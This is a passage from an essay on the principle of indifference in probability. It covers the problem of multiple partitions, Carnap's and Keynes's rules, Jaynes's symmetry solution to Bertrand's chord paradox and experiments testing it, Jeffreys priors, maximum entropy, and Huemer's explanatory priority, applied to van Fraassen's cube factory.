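In *Cluelessness* (2016), a paper on how far we can foresee the consequences of our actions, Greaves calls this conflict "the problem of multiple partitions". It arises in particular from what she calls selective fine-graining, dividing some members of a partition and leaving the others whole. For example, going from "red or not red" to "red, blue, black or other" splits "not red" into three parts and leaves "red" whole.

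The conflict also arises, with fewer possibilities, when two coins have been tossed and we haven't seen the result. We can describe the result by the number of heads (0, 1 or 2) or by the sequence, which lists one named coin's result and then the other's. Each description gives a proper partition, but the principle assigns different probabilities to the same events depending on which one we use.

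| Result | Equal probability for each number of heads | Equal probability for each sequence |
|---|---|---|
| Two heads | 1/3 | 1/4 |
| One head, one tail | 1/3 | 1/2 |
| Two tails | 1/3 | 1/4 |

Most people who know a little probability will choose the right-hand column without hesitation. It is harder to justify that choice with a reason that also applies to the book.

### Dividing as finely as possible

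The natural explanation is that "one head, one tail" covers two possibilities, heads on the first coin only and heads on the second only, which we should count separately. On this view, the conflict comes from applying the principle to too coarse a partition.

We need more than fineness to choose a partition. We could split "two heads" into "two heads and it is raining" and "two heads and it is not raining" and leave the other three sequences alone. Equal probabilities over the resulting five possibilities would give 2/5 for two heads. Keynes ruled out such splits by applying the principle only to indivisible alternatives. An alternative is divisible if, on our evidence, we can split it into two parts that exclude each other, are both possible, and have the same form as the original alternatives. A sequence such as "heads, tails" is indivisible because we can't split it into further sequences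 of the two coins, and splitting it by the weather would introduce alternatives of a different form.

Keynes's rule also excludes "red" and "not red", because "not red" contains "black" and "blue". The rule depends on counting our understanding of the words as part of our evidence. Someone who understands "not red" knows that it covers many colours, so their evidence about the two possibilities is not symmetrical. The philosopher Roger White has more recently made a similar suggestion, that the mistake may be to judge two possibilities evidentially symmetric too readily. Greaves thinks this point is important but compares it to moving a bump in a carpet, since we would still need to know which possibilities are symmetric.

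The rule works well where indivisible alternatives exist. *On the Principle of Indifference* (2012), a defence of the classical theory of probability, applies it to a pack of cards. "Spade" and "not a spade" are unequal alternatives because "not a spade" divides into three suits. Counting the 52 cards gives the correct probability of 1/4 for a spade.

The paper extends the idea to biased coins, which critics often bring up because a biased coin has the same two faces as a fair one. Suppose a machine can launch a coin at ten speeds, starting heads up or tails up, and the 20 possible tosses are equally probable. If the coin is perfectly symmetrical, starting it the other way up reverses the result, so ten tosses end in heads and ten in tails. A coin biased towards heads must land heads from both starting positions at one speed or more. If it does so at exactly one speed, and the other nine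 speeds still give one head and one tail each, heads comes up in 11 of the 20 tosses and has a probability of 0.55.

This account of bias is attractive, but it depends heavily on the machine having ten settings. Tossing the coin by hand brings back the problem of the cubes. The speed can then take any value within some range, and equal ranges of speed are not equal ranges of energy, which grows with the square of the speed.

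Adlam (2024), in *Against Self-Location*, argues that this is true of every real case described with a short list of outcomes. A die can come to rest in a practically continuous range of positions, which we group into "one to six". We could also group them into "1 or not 1", a valid partition that gives nobody a reason to bet at even odds on a 1. Adlam thinks that a good partition matches the symmetries of the process that produces the outcome, and that we often choose well because our sense of a natural partition probably developed from dealing with common processes. That seems right for the two coins. We prefer the four sequences partly because they are finer, but also because we know that ordinary coins land either way about equally often and don't influence each other.

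When we lack that knowledge, the finer partition can be the worse choice. Suppose an urn contains black and white balls in an unknown proportion and we draw them one at a time. If all sequences of colours are equally probable, we learn nothing about the next colour from those already drawn. As *On the Principle of Indifference* explains, this was the philosopher Rudolf Carnap's objection to Keynes's method. After 99 black balls in a row, the probability that the hundredth is black would still be 1/2. Carnap instead gave equal probability to each possible number of black balls, then divided that probability equally among the sequences with that number. For two draws, his method gives 1/3 to two black balls, 1/3 to two white balls, and 1/6 to each of the mixed sequences. A first black ball then raises the probability of a second from 1/2 to 2/3, and after 99 black balls the probability of another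 is 100/101.

The uniform prior on a coin's chance of landing heads, which came up in the LLM-Prior experiment, also makes 0, 1 and 2 heads equally probable in two tosses, so it agrees with the coarser partition.

Carnap's method has its own failures. It allows learning where there is nothing to learn, for example when we know that the urn is half black and half white and we return each ball after drawing it. Von Kries gave an example with playing cards, which Keynes repeats. Two cards from different packs lie face down, and we turn one over and find that it is black. If "both black", "one of each" and "both red" started out equally probable, the other card is black with probability 2/3, because we were twice as likely to turn over a black card if both were black as if there was one of each. But with two ordinary packs, the colour of one card has no bearing on the colour of the other, so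 the probability should be 1/2. We need equal probabilities for the sequences of colours with the cards, and something like Carnap's weighting with an urn whose contents we don't know. We can tell which method to use only from what we know about cards and urns. *On the Principle of Indifference* acknowledges a further difficulty for Carnap, who proved that his weighting was one of infinitely many that allow learning from experience.

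### When there is no finest partition

Unlike the coins, the colours have no finest partition. Red divides into crimson, scarlet and other shades, and each of these divides again. If we list crimson, scarlet, blue, black and other, and treat crimson and scarlet as the only reds, the probability of red rises from 1/4 to 2/5 only because we split red into two categories. If we knew the bookbinder used exactly eight particular cloths, we would have eight indivisible alternatives, but Keynes's example doesn't include that information. His rule excludes the partition into "red" and "not red" but doesn't provide another.

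To divide all the colours evenly, so that red gets its fair share of shades, we would need a way of deciding when two groups of shades are equally large. Norton's example of coloured light showed that two ranges of equal width in wavelength have different widths in frequency. In 1892 A. Nitsche proposed counting the smallest intervals that are physically distinguishable. Keynes replied that if we don't know how many such intervals there are, the principle applies to the larger ranges as before. He thought that even if we do know, counting them may only give us one more system of measurement, as conventional as the others.

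Countries provide a finest partition of a sort, but the resulting probabilities depend on political borders. Keynes noted that a man about whom we know nothing seems as likely to live in Great Britain as in France, and that the same seems true of Ireland and France, and of the British Isles and France. These three judgments can't all be true. He later removed the contradiction by defining "country" so that no country can contain two others. If Great Britain, Ireland and France are the only countries in question, the man lives in Ireland with probability 1/3. If Scotland then became independent, this would drop to 1/4, even if nobody moved.

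For continuous quantities, Keynes proposed cutting a line into equal intervals before applying the principle. Each interval is then one alternative, and none contains another of the same length. Ramsey (1922) objected in his review of Keynes's book, *Mr Keynes on Probability*, that we can do the same with both density and specific volume, and the old contradiction returns. Keynes had ruled out that example, arguing that density and specific volume have no definite units for defining equal ranges. But his formal rule does not include this condition, and the condition would not help with the cubes, whose edges and volumes both have definite units. Cutting the edge range into millimetres gives 20 intervals, ten of them below 1 cm, so the probability of a short edge is 1/2. Cutting the volume range into cubic centimetres gives eight intervals, one of them for the short edges, so the probability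 is 1/8.

We can also combine the two sets of intervals into a partition finer than either. Six of the boundaries between cubic centimetres fall at edge lengths that aren't a whole number of millimetres, so the combined partition has 26 members. Ten of them are below 1 cm, so if all 26 are equally probable, the probability of an edge shorter than 1 cm is 10/26, or about 0.38. We can get almost any probability by choosing where to make further cuts.

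Ramsey concluded that the principle applies only when the evidence is symmetrical between a finite number of fully specific possibilities, such as the faces of a die, which he called absolute determinates. Dice, coins and cards can meet these conditions. He thought there is no probability for a point on a line, because there is no logical relation between what we know and the conclusion. The same would be true of the size of van Fraassen's cube. This view is consistent, but it means we can't use the principle for most of the questions where we have no other source of a probability.

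Liu (2024), in *How to be indifferent*, defends the principle without limiting it to finite cases. He treats the problem of multiple partitions as an instance of a general dispute over whether a body of evidence always determines one fully rational set of credences. He gives one response for philosophers who think it does and another for those who think it sometimes doesn't. On the more permissive view, one person could presumably have a credence of 1/2 that the cube has a short edge and another a credence of 1/8, and both could be rational, as long as neither held both credences at once.

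## Choosing a description by symmetry

If several descriptions of a problem seem equally natural, a defender of the principle of indifference can look for something in the problem that favours one of them. The physicist E. T. Jaynes noted that Bertrand did not specify the circle's size, its position, or the direction from which we view it. If the question has a single answer, that answer can't depend on any of these. In *The Well-Posed Problem* (1973), Jaynes argued that this requirement is enough to fix the probability of a longer chord at 1/2.

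Jaynes's main idea was to apply indifference to problems instead of events. He thought our intuition was unreliable when we judge two ranges of angle or distance to be equally probable. He considered it safer to judge that two problems are the same and then require the same probabilities in both. The changes that we judge to leave a problem the same, such as rotations or rescalings, form a transformation group. In poker, for example, nobody specifies the order of the pack before the shuffle, so the probability of a hand must stay the same under every reordering of the 52 cards. This gives the usual odds. Most unspecified details, such as Jaynes's example of the number of oysters in Chesapeake Bay, which Bertrand also left out, don't help determine the probabilities.

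### Rotation, scale and translation

Jaynes imagined tossing long straws onto a circle drawn on the floor and counting only those that cross it. He described each resulting chord by its midpoint's distance r and direction θ from the centre, and looked for the midpoint's probability density over the area of the circle.

He began with rotation. Two observers who face different ways measure θ from different lines. They have the same information, so they must use the same density. They are watching the same straws, so one observer's density must turn into the other's when we rotate it by the angle between them. Both conditions hold for every angle only if the density does not depend on θ. All three of Bertrand's methods pass this test, and Swanson proved that rotation alone allows every answer from 0 to 1.

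The next step concerns scale. Draw a smaller circle with the same centre and a radius of aR, where a is a fraction. Every straw that crosses the small circle also crosses the large one. If size makes no difference, the straws that cross the small circle must be spread over it just as the whole set is spread over the large one. Jaynes wrote this condition as an equation for the density and solved it. A shorter route is to let F(a) be the probability that a chord's midpoint lies within aR of the centre. Among the straws that cross the small circle, the proportion whose midpoints lie within a fraction b of its radius is F(ab) ÷ F(a). Scale invariance requires this proportion to equal F(b), and so:

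F(ab) = F(a) × F(b)

The only continuous solutions that rise from 0 to 1 are powers, F(a) = a^q with q > 0. The density of r is then proportional to r^(q−1). A thin ring at distance r has area proportional to r, so the density per unit area is proportional to r^(q−2), which is Jaynes's result. A chord is longer than the side of the triangle when r is below R/2, so the probability of a longer chord is (1/2)^q.

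These are the answers we got earlier by making a power of the distance uniform. The direction method has q = 1 and the midpoint method has q = 2, so both are still allowed. The angle method is ruled out because its F is not a power. If straws fell so that the angle method was right for one circle, the probability of a longer chord would be 1/3 for that circle but about 0.48 for a circle half the size with the same centre.

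Translation invariance determines q. Suppose we slide the circle a short distance b across the floor without moving the straws. If θ is the angle between the direction of the slide and the direction from the centre to a chord's midpoint, the chord's distance from the centre changes from r to |r − b cos θ|. The problem doesn't specify the circle's position, so the same density must apply before and after the slide, and any group of straws must have the same probability in both cases. This requires r^(q−1) to equal |r − b cos θ|^(q−1) for all r and θ, which is possible only if q = 1. The distance r is therefore uniform, and the answer is 1/2.

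We can see why by looking only at straws that lie in one direction. Moving the circle sideways adds the same amount to all their positions relative to its centre, and an even spread is the only distribution that such shifts leave unchanged. Jaynes noted that translation alone would have been enough to determine the distribution. He still had to check the result against the scale condition, because a problem can have so many symmetries that no distribution satisfies them all.

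### The first straw experiment

Henri Poincaré had already used an argument from rotations and translations in 1912, and Jaynes admitted that it had convinced few people. One objection is that Bertrand's question doesn't guarantee that real straws will fall symmetrically. Jaynes replied that he was looking for the distribution that describes our knowledge, and that any match with frequencies would be a bonus.

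He did expect a match, however. If the chords followed any other distribution, their lengths would be distributed differently on circles in slightly different places. Someone who can't be sure of hitting the circle lacks the skill to produce such differences consistently. A precise machine could produce them, so the prediction applies only to throws whose uncertainty is large compared with the circle.

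Jaynes and a colleague, Charles Tyler, tested this by tossing broom straws from a standing position onto a circle 5 inches across. They sorted the lengths of 128 chords into ten groups, and the counts fitted the predicted distribution very closely. If the true probability were 1/2, the proportion of longer chords in 128 tosses would typically be within about four percentage points of a half. The experiment was therefore large enough to distinguish Jaynes's answer of 1/2 from 1/3 and 1/4, at least for straws thrown in this way.

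### The same symmetries with darts and sticks

Shackel objects that tossing straws changes the question. Jaynes's translation step compares the chords that one straw makes in two circles. With straws, choosing a chord in one circle also chooses a chord in every other circle that the same line crosses. Bertrand asked about a chord of any circle, but he did not say that the choices were linked in this way.

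Drory made the objection much stronger by applying rotation, scale and translation invariance to other ways of choosing a chord. In one of them, someone throws a dart with a straw attached that can turn. After the dart lands inside the circle, the thrower turns the straw until the dart is at the midpoint of the chord. If we slide the circle, the midpoint stays in place and the chord changes, whereas with Jaynes's straws the line stayed in place and the midpoint changed. Translation invariance then requires midpoints to have the same density per unit of area throughout the circle, so q = 2 and the probability is 1/4.

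Another procedure uses a spinner. The experimenter spins it at the centre to choose a point on the circumference, walks to that point, and spins again to choose the direction of the chord. The procedure involves only angles, so resizing the circle or moving it beforehand has no effect. But the experimenter could be facing any direction at each spin, which adds an arbitrary constant to each angle, and only a uniform distribution over both angles is unaffected by this. This gives the answer 1/3, which Jaynes thought he had excluded.

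Drory also tested a case in which a physical object forms the chord, as in Jaynes's experiment. He stood a thin pointed stick on the circumference and let it fall. One stick can form chords in two circles only if both pass through the point where it stood, so moving the circle amounts to rotating it about that point. This adds a constant to the angle at which the stick falls, and the answer is again 1/3. In 700 trials, the stick fell across the circle 363 times and formed a chord longer than the side of the inscribed triangle 123 times, a proportion of 0.339. That sample is large enough to rule out 1/2 for this procedure.

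Jaynes's defenders have a good reply, which is that his straws fall without regard to the circle, while Drory's procedures of centring a straw on a dart or standing a stick on the circumference require someone to know where the circle is. If "at random" means that the line is independent of the circle, Jaynes's derivation is right and Drory's procedures are irrelevant. But this independence depends on how the chord was produced, which Bertrand's question leaves unspecified. Drory concludes that transformation groups are useful for finding the distribution once we know the procedure, but that we can't use them to choose the procedure.

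Even the tossed straw needs a further specification. Liu and Adams (2018), in *Experimental tests of Bertrand's question and the Duhem-Quine problem*, threw a straw 3,600 times, photographed where it landed, and added circles of different sizes and positions to the photographs afterwards. They counted a throw only if the straw crossed the circle's edge twice. If d is the circle's diameter divided by the length of the straw, geometry gives the probability of a longer chord as:

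P = (12 − (2π + 3√3)d) ÷ (24 − 6πd)

This probability equals 1/2 only in the limit of an infinitely long straw. It is about 0.49 for a straw nine times as long as the diameter, and falls to 1/3 when d is about 0.77 and to 1/4 when d is about 0.89. It is lower for shorter straws because they have less room to reach across a long chord than across a short one. The measurements followed the formula fairly well, except for straws only slightly longer than the diameter, where Liu and Adams suspect that the limited size of their photographs distorted the results.

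Jaynes did not report the length of his broom straws. If they were three times the diameter of his circle and he counted them in the same way, the formula gives 0.46, and 128 tosses were too few to distinguish that from 0.5.

### Quantities with an arbitrary unit

Symmetry works better for some measured quantities. In *Indifference*, van Fraassen presents its successes in detail before arguing that they don't save the principle. If the zero point of a scale is arbitrary, as it is for positions along a line, adding a constant to every value should make no difference. The only measure unchanged by every such shift gives equal weight to equal lengths, so the prior is uniform.

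Edge length, weight and density each have a true zero but an arbitrary unit, which suggests using a measure that doesn't depend on the unit. The interval from a to b should then have the same measure as the interval from ka to kb, for any positive k. Up to a constant factor, the only such measure is log b − log a. It gives the log-uniform prior, under which 1 to 10 has the same measure as 10 to 100. The prior's density at x is proportional to 1/x.

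Suppose we know that a cube's edge is between 1 and 3 cm and want the probability that it is below 2 cm. The log-uniform prior gives log 2 ÷ log 3, or 0.631. In terms of the area of a face, the range is 1 to 9 cm² and the threshold is 4 cm², so the log-uniform prior gives log 4 ÷ log 9, which is 2 log 2 ÷ 2 log 3, or 0.631 again. Volume gives the same number, because taking logarithms turns the power into a multiplier, which cancels. Uniform priors on edge, area and volume give 0.50, 0.375 and 0.27.

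The same prior removes von Kries's conflict between specific volume and density, because one is the reciprocal of the other and taking a reciprocal only reverses the sign of the logarithm.

The logarithmic measure does not solve van Fraassen's original cube factory problem. His cubes had edges of up to 2 cm with no minimum, and the logarithmic measure of any interval that reaches down to zero is infinite. We could add a minimum, but the result depends heavily on it. The probability of an edge below 1 cm is 0.77 if edges range from 0.1 to 2 cm, and 0.91 if they range from 0.001 to 2 cm. As the minimum approaches zero, the probability approaches 1.

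The arbitrariness of the unit also doesn't single out the log-uniform prior. A uniform prior on edges between 1 and 3 cm remains uniform when we convert everything, including the limits, to inches. A prior that is uniform on volume likewise remains uniform on volume. Any density proportional to a power of the edge keeps its form in this way, just as any power q passed Jaynes's scale test for chords. To single out the log-uniform prior, we must also assume that intervals whose endpoints have the same ratio, such as 1 to 1.5 cm and 2 to 3 cm, are equally probable. This is plausible for someone who has no idea of a quantity's order of magnitude, but it is harder to justify for someone who knows that an edge is between 1 and 3 cm.

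Wine and water cause a more serious problem, which van Fraassen credits to the philosopher Peter Milne. We again want the probability that at least half of the glass is water. A log-uniform prior on the fraction of water, which lies between 0.1 and 0.9, gives:

(log 0.9 − log 0.5) ÷ (log 0.9 − log 0.1) = 0.267

The ratio of wine to water lies between 1/9 and 9, and at least half the glass is water when the ratio is no more than 1. A log-uniform prior on the ratio gives:

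(log 1 − log 1/9) ÷ (log 9 − log 1/9) = 0.5

Both quantities are positive, and the unit of volume is as irrelevant here as it was for the cubes, so we have no better reason to treat one as log-uniform than the other. Starting with the fraction of wine would give a third answer, 0.733.

The conflict arises because the fraction of water is 1 ÷ (1 + the ratio of wine to water), which involves both addition and division. A uniform prior stays uniform when we add a constant or multiply by a constant. A log-uniform prior stays log-uniform when we multiply by a constant, raise to a power or take a reciprocal. Neither keeps its form when we add 1 and then take the reciprocal, and we can't compromise between them because each symmetry already determines its own measure.

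The symmetry between the two liquids supports 0.5, as the log-uniform prior on the ratio gives, but as before, symmetry leaves other questions open. For example, the probability that there is between 2.5 and 7.5 cc of water is 0.5 under that prior and 0.63 under a uniform prior on the fraction.

Jaynes conceded that he did not know how to apply his method to wine and water. He suggested that the puzzle leaves so much unspecified that no distribution could respect all the resulting symmetries. He also proposed that we presume a problem has a definite solution until someone proves otherwise. As van Fraassen observes, this is advice about how to approach problems, which is much weaker than a rule that supplies their probabilities. A sufficiently well-behaved transformation group determines an essentially unique measure, but we still have to choose the group, and that choice is a substantive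 assumption about the situation.

### Jeffreys's prior

Harold Jeffreys, a British geophysicist and statistician, found a way to avoid choosing a parameter. His prior depends on the experiment we plan to use to learn about the unknown quantity, and it gives more weight to regions where the data would be more sensitive to small changes in that quantity.

Fisher information measures this sensitivity. To calculate it, we take the logarithm of the probability of each possible result, find its slope with respect to the parameter, square that slope, and average over the results. Jeffreys's prior has a density proportional to the square root of the Fisher information.

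Take one toss of a coin whose chance of heads is p. The logarithm is log p for heads, with slope 1/p, and log(1 − p) for tails, with slope −1/(1 − p). Heads has probability p and tails has probability 1 − p, so the average squared slope is:

p × 1/p² + (1 − p) × 1/(1 − p)² = 1/p + 1/(1 − p) = 1/(p(1 − p))

The prior is therefore proportional to 1/√(p(1 − p)), and dividing by π makes its total probability 1. It puts more probability near 0 and 1 than a uniform prior does. A fixed number n of tosses multiplies the information by n at every value of p, so the prior stays the same.

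Because of the square root, Jeffreys's rule gives the same distribution whether we apply it to p and convert the result to g(p), or apply it to g(p) directly. Describing the coin by g(p) instead of p divides each slope by the slope of g, and so divides the Fisher information by the square of g's slope. Its square root is then divided by the slope of g, as the change-of-variables rule requires.

Jeffreys's rule therefore removes the earlier conflict over pairs of tosses. It gives a probability of about 0.64 that p², the chance of two heads in a row, is below one half, whether we start from p or from p². Uniform priors on p and p² gave 0.71 and 0.5 respectively.

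A drawback of Jeffreys's prior is that it depends on when we intend to stop tossing. If we plan to stop at the first head, the expected number of tosses is 1/p, and each toss carries information 1/(p(1 − p)), so the total is 1/(p²(1 − p)). The prior is now proportional to 1/(p√(1 − p)), which puts far more weight on small values of p. The area under this curve is infinite, so the prior is not strictly a probability distribution, but it becomes one once we update on a head. Waiting for a larger fixed number of heads gives the same prior.

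Two people watch the same ten tosses of a coin and see the third head on the tenth toss. One had planned to toss ten times, and the other had planned to stop at the third head. If both use Jeffreys's prior, the first assigns a probability of about 0.318 to heads on the next toss, and the second assigns 0.286. A plan to stop at the third head is no evidence about how the coin is weighted, though someone could argue that the design of the experiment is part of each person's information.

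The cube factory has an even more basic problem, because the puzzle doesn't specify an experiment. If we plan to measure the edge with a ruler whose typical error is the same for every cube, Jeffreys's prior is uniform on the edge. If we plan to weigh the cubes on a scale whose typical error is the same for every weight, the prior is uniform on weight, and therefore on volume. An instrument with a constant percentage error gives a log-uniform prior. Jeffreys's rule makes the choice of parameter irrelevant, but the prior still depends on the choice of instrument, so we can still disagree about whether it should be uniform on edge or on volume.

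In *Indifference*, van Fraassen agrees with the statistician A. P. Dawid that the search for invariant priors offers many choices in some problems and no choice without objections in others.

### Relabelling the events

Another response is to accept that indifference gives different results under different descriptions, but deny that this is a fault. In *Defusing Bertrand's paradox*, Gyenis and Rédei (2015) state the principle using Haar measures. A Haar measure gives a set the same size after any movement in a certain group, just as rotating an arc of a circle doesn't change its length. Labelling invariance is roughly the condition that renaming the events should match one Haar measure with another, so that an event keeps its probability under its new name. Gyenis and Rédei prove that this condition fails in general, and interpret Bertrand's paradox as a proof of the failure.

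We can label each point on a circle of circumference 1 by its distance x around the circle from a fixed mark, and then relabel it as x². The new labels also run from 0 to 1, and we could arrange them evenly around a second circle. The points with x below 1/2 take up half of the first circle but a quarter of the second, because their new labels are below 1/4.

Gyenis and Rédei argue that this does not make probabilities depend on labels. In the illustration, renaming the points leaves the probability of the original half at 1/2. To get 1/4, we also have to replace the first circle's measure with the second's. That gives a different probability model, and scientists choose between models all the time. Gyenis and Rédei also argue that Sorin Bangu's proposal to allow only relabellings that preserve randomness can't block the paradox in any non-trivial way.

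This makes indifference consistent but removes much of its purpose. The Haar measure follows once someone has chosen a space and a group of movements, but that choice is part of modelling the situation. Gyenis and Rédei conclude that no version of the principle can guarantee accurate predictions. Someone who knows only that a factory makes cubes with sides of up to 2 cm has no model yet, and was hoping the principle would provide one.

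### Maximum entropy

Jaynes also championed a different rule, which is to choose the distribution with the greatest entropy among those that fit what we know. Entropy measures how uncertain a distribution leaves us about the outcome. To calculate it for a list of outcomes, we multiply each probability by its logarithm, add the results and reverse the sign. If we know only that a die has six faces, entropy is greatest when each face has a probability of 1/6, so the rule agrees with the principle of indifference. If we also learn that the average score is 4.5, the rule uses this partial information and assigns higher probabilities to higher faces.

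The entropy of a continuous quantity depends on the parameter we use to describe it, because the usual definition replaces the sum with an integral over the density, and the density changes with the parameter. In the cube factory, a uniform prior on edge length has the greatest possible entropy if we calculate entropy over edge lengths. If we calculate it over volumes, the same prior has an entropy of about 1.18 in natural logarithms, and a uniform prior on volume has the greatest possible entropy, about 2.08.

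Shackel and Rowbottom (2019), in *Bertrand's Paradox and the Maximum Entropy Principle*, ask whether maximum entropy could still settle the chord problem. They point out that Jaynes never tried this. The abstract of his 1973 paper mentions maximum entropy, but his derivation uses only symmetry. A set of chords has no measure of its own, so we must choose one before we can calculate any entropy, and there are infinitely many to choose from.

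Their main argument starts from the fact that continuous distributions can have unlimited entropy, so many such distributions over the chords are tied for the maximum. Bertrand's paradox returns if these distributions give different probabilities for a longer chord. If they all give the same probability, it must be 1/2, because we can always use a measure that exchanges the longer chords with all the others, so any distribution that gave more than 1/2 would have a counterpart that gave less.

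But the same reasoning also gives a probability of 1/2 to chords shorter than half the triangle's side, and 1/2 to chords between half the side and the whole side. Together these groups make up all the chords no longer than the side, so their combined probability would be 1 when it should be 1/2. Shackel and Rowbottom present this as a new paradox, specific to maximum entropy.

The argument depends on allowing every way of borrowing a measure, including ones that make no geometrical sense. Shackel and Rowbottom reply that the rule was meant to choose the least biased distribution, and that we can't exclude the most uncertain candidates just because they are inconvenient. A supporter of maximum entropy might still refuse to count those candidates as descriptions of a chord.

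Their fallback argument works even if we exclude unlimited entropies. The greatest entropy then belongs to a uniform distribution over whatever space we use. The angle method and the direction method are each uniform over their own space, so both maximize entropy, but they give different probabilities, 1/3 and 1/2. We could instead measure entropy relative to a reference distribution, but without further information, maximizing it just returns that distribution. As Shackel and Rowbottom note about a closely related method, the problem was that we had no distribution to start from.

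### Averaging over the methods

If no argument singles out one method, we could apply meta-indifference and spread our credence evenly over the methods. With equal weight on Bertrand's three methods, the average probability of a longer chord is 13/36, or about 0.36. An average of coherent distributions is also coherent, so a person who adopted it would at least have one credence for each event.

The average depends on which methods we list, so the problem of multiple partitions arises again, with descriptions in place of colours. If we leave out the midpoint method, as Shackel recommends, the average is 5/12, or about 0.42. For the cube factory, equal weights for edge length, face area and volume give a probability of about 0.29 for a short edge. Adding the diagonal of a face as a fourth quantity raises this to 0.34, because the diagonal gives the same probability as the edge length.

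Shackel considers the general version, in which we average over every probability distribution on the set of chords. Averaging over infinitely many distributions requires a measure that assigns a weight to each group of them. But the set of distributions is at least as abstract as the set of chords and has no natural measure either. We could use infinitely many measures, and some of them give contradictory averages, so Bertrand's paradox recurs one level up. Applying indifference to these measures would require yet another measure, which leads to an infinite regress.

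This also affects Marinoff's reply that Bertrand's question is ambiguous. Shackel argues that someone who doesn't know the procedure can always get a probability from meta-indifference, so a supporter of the principle can't say that no such probability exists. The problem is that meta-indifference gives more than one probability for the same question.

In *Solving the hard problem of Bertrand's paradox* (2014), Aerts and Sassoli de Bianchi later proposed a specific way to do the averaging. They first ask what is being thrown, since tossing a stick is a different problem from tossing two pebbles onto the circumference. For the stick, they average over every "way of tossing", meaning every distribution of results that some manner of throwing would produce. To do this, they divide the diameter perpendicular to the stick into equal cells and define simplified ways of tossing, each of which spreads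 its probability evenly over some of the cells and gives none to the rest.

With four cells there are 15 such patterns, one for each non-empty selection of cells, and the longer chords are those that cross the middle two. Each cell appears equally often across the patterns, so its average probability is 1/4. A longer chord therefore has an average probability of 1/2. The result is the same for any number of cells that we can divide this way, and Aerts and Sassoli de Bianchi take the limit as the cells become infinitely narrow. The same method gives 1/3 for two pebbles and 1/4 for one pebble that marks the midpoint.

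Shackel objects in a later book that equal weights for these patterns are only one choice among many. Sassoli de Bianchi answers with a theorem in *Invariant universal averages and Bertrand's paradox*. It covers any weighting of the distributions that treats cells of equal length alike, so that cutting up the diameter and rearranging the pieces leaves the weighting unchanged. Every cell must then have the same average probability. These averages sum to 1, so with n cells each is 1/n, and the overall average is uniform. Infinitely many weightings meet the condition, and all of them lead to the same answer, so we don't need a third level of indifference to choose between them.

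That answers the regress well only for someone who already accepts that cells of equal length are interchangeable. Shackel also objected that we could apply the method to any other way of naming the chords and get a different result. Sassoli de Bianchi concedes the mathematical point, and proves that no probability distribution can stay the same under both these rearrangements and arbitrary changes to the lengths of the intervals. We can't determine by averaging which cells are equal, and he holds that we need a physical model of the thing being thrown to do so. In the cube factory, averaging over equal cells of edge length gives a short edge a probability of 1/2, averaging over equal cells of volume gives it 1/8, and we know nothing about how the factory makes its cubes.

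## Choosing a description by explanation, naturalness or simplicity

One way to defend the principle of indifference is to argue that one description of the possibilities is more basic than the others and should therefore get the uniform prior. In *Explanationist Aid for the Theory of Inductive Logic*, Huemer (2009) proposes the Explanatory Priority Proviso, a rule that we should apply indifference at the most explanatorily basic level. If one quantity's value explains another's, we give the first quantity a uniform prior and work out the probabilities of the second from it.

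### Huemer's order of explanation

In one of Huemer's examples, someone draws a marble from a bag containing only red, blue and green marbles, then turns a lamp on if the marble is red and off otherwise. Indifference over the lamp's two states gives a probability of 1/2 that the lamp is on, and therefore that the marble is red. Indifference over the three colours gives 1/3 for both. Almost everyone will prefer 1/3, which Huemer explains by saying that the draw caused the state of the lamp.

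Huemer counts causes as prior to their effects, earlier events as prior to later ones, parts as prior to wholes, and a fact as prior to whatever holds in virtue of it. Suppose scientists have built a conscious brain and put it in one of 4 million possible physical states, of which 100,000 are painful, 50,000 are pleasurable and the rest are neutral. The physical state determines the feeling, so Huemer gives each physical state equal probability and gets 0.025 for pain. Giving the three kinds of feeling equal probability would yield 1/3.

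In both examples the more basic partition is also the finer one, so someone who preferred finer partitions would get the same answers. A car journey is a better test. Sue has driven 100 miles in between one and two hours, so her average speed was between 50 and 100 miles per hour. A uniform prior on the duration gives a probability of 1/2 that she took less than an hour and a half. This is equivalent to her average speed being above 66.7 miles per hour, but a uniform prior on speed gives that a probability of 2/3. Huemer chooses 2/3 because, over a fixed distance, the speed causes the duration.

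He doesn't think it matters that we usually define speed in terms of distance and time. Someone who learned the concept of speed first and defined duration in terms of it would have the same evidence about Sue and should give the same answer.

Whether speed explains duration depends on how Sue planned the trip. If she chose an arrival time and adjusted her driving to meet it, the planned duration explains the speed, and the rule gives 1/2. Looking for a more basic quantity can also change the answer greatly. An average speed depends on the speeds over the parts of the trip, and Huemer counts parts as prior to wholes. Suppose Sue drove each of the 100 miles at a steady speed between 50 and 100 miles per hour. If all combinations of 100 speeds are equally probable, fast and slow miles nearly always balance out, the total time stays close to 1.39 hours, and the probability of a trip under an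 hour and a half is above 0.999. Huemer could sensibly reply that the speeds have a common cause, such as the road or Sue's habits, which is prior to all of them, but this reply relies on knowledge of how people drive.

### Learning from experience

Huemer, whose main aim was to justify learning from experience, gives a reason for the weighting that Carnap used for the urn. A physical process that produces either A or B has some objective chance of producing A, and that chance explains the results. Huemer therefore assigns the uniform prior to the chance. With that prior, a long run of A's is strong evidence that the next result will also be A.

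This argument depends on a disputed view of laws and chances. Followers of Hume hold that laws and chances only summarise what happens, which would make the individual events more basic. The same rule would then give every sequence equal probability, so nobody could learn anything from the run of A's. Huemer agrees that this follows and counts it as a reason to reject the Humean view.

In *The Principle of Indifference and Inductive Skepticism*, Smithson objects that the order of explanation can't be used to choose between partitions at the same level. One hypothesis is that the chance of A is constant, and another is that it has been constant until now but will be zero from now on. Both fit the past equally well, and if they start with equal probabilities, the probability of another A approaches 1/2 as the run of As gets longer. Smithson finds a similar problem with theories of what laws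 are. If we list deterministic, probabilistic and Humean laws, Humean laws get a probability of 1/3, but if we list only Humean and non-Humean laws, they get 1/2. This is the same problem as with the coloured book, and neither list is explanatorily prior to the other.

### Two machines for making cubes

Suppose an operator sets the edge length on a dial and the factory's machine cuts iron cubes to that size. The edge length explains the volume, so Huemer's rule gives a probability of 1/2 that the edge is below 1 cm. If the machine instead pours a measured volume of molten iron into an adjustable mould, the volume explains the edge length, and the probability is 1/8. Each answer is reasonable for someone who knows which machine the factory uses, but van Fraassen's puzzle doesn't mention a machine. Smithson comments that it is not obvious how Huemer's rule would apply to the puzzle.

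Even knowing how the machine works may not settle which description to use. If customers order cubes by weight, and the operator sets the dial to the edge length that gives the right weight, then the weight explains the setting and the answer is 1/8 again.

We could look for an order of explanation within the cube itself. A cube plausibly has its volume because of the length of its edges, which favours 1/2. But the cube is made of iron atoms, whose number is proportional to its volume, so if parts are prior to wholes, the answer should be 1/8. So two kinds of priority on Huemer's list support different answers.

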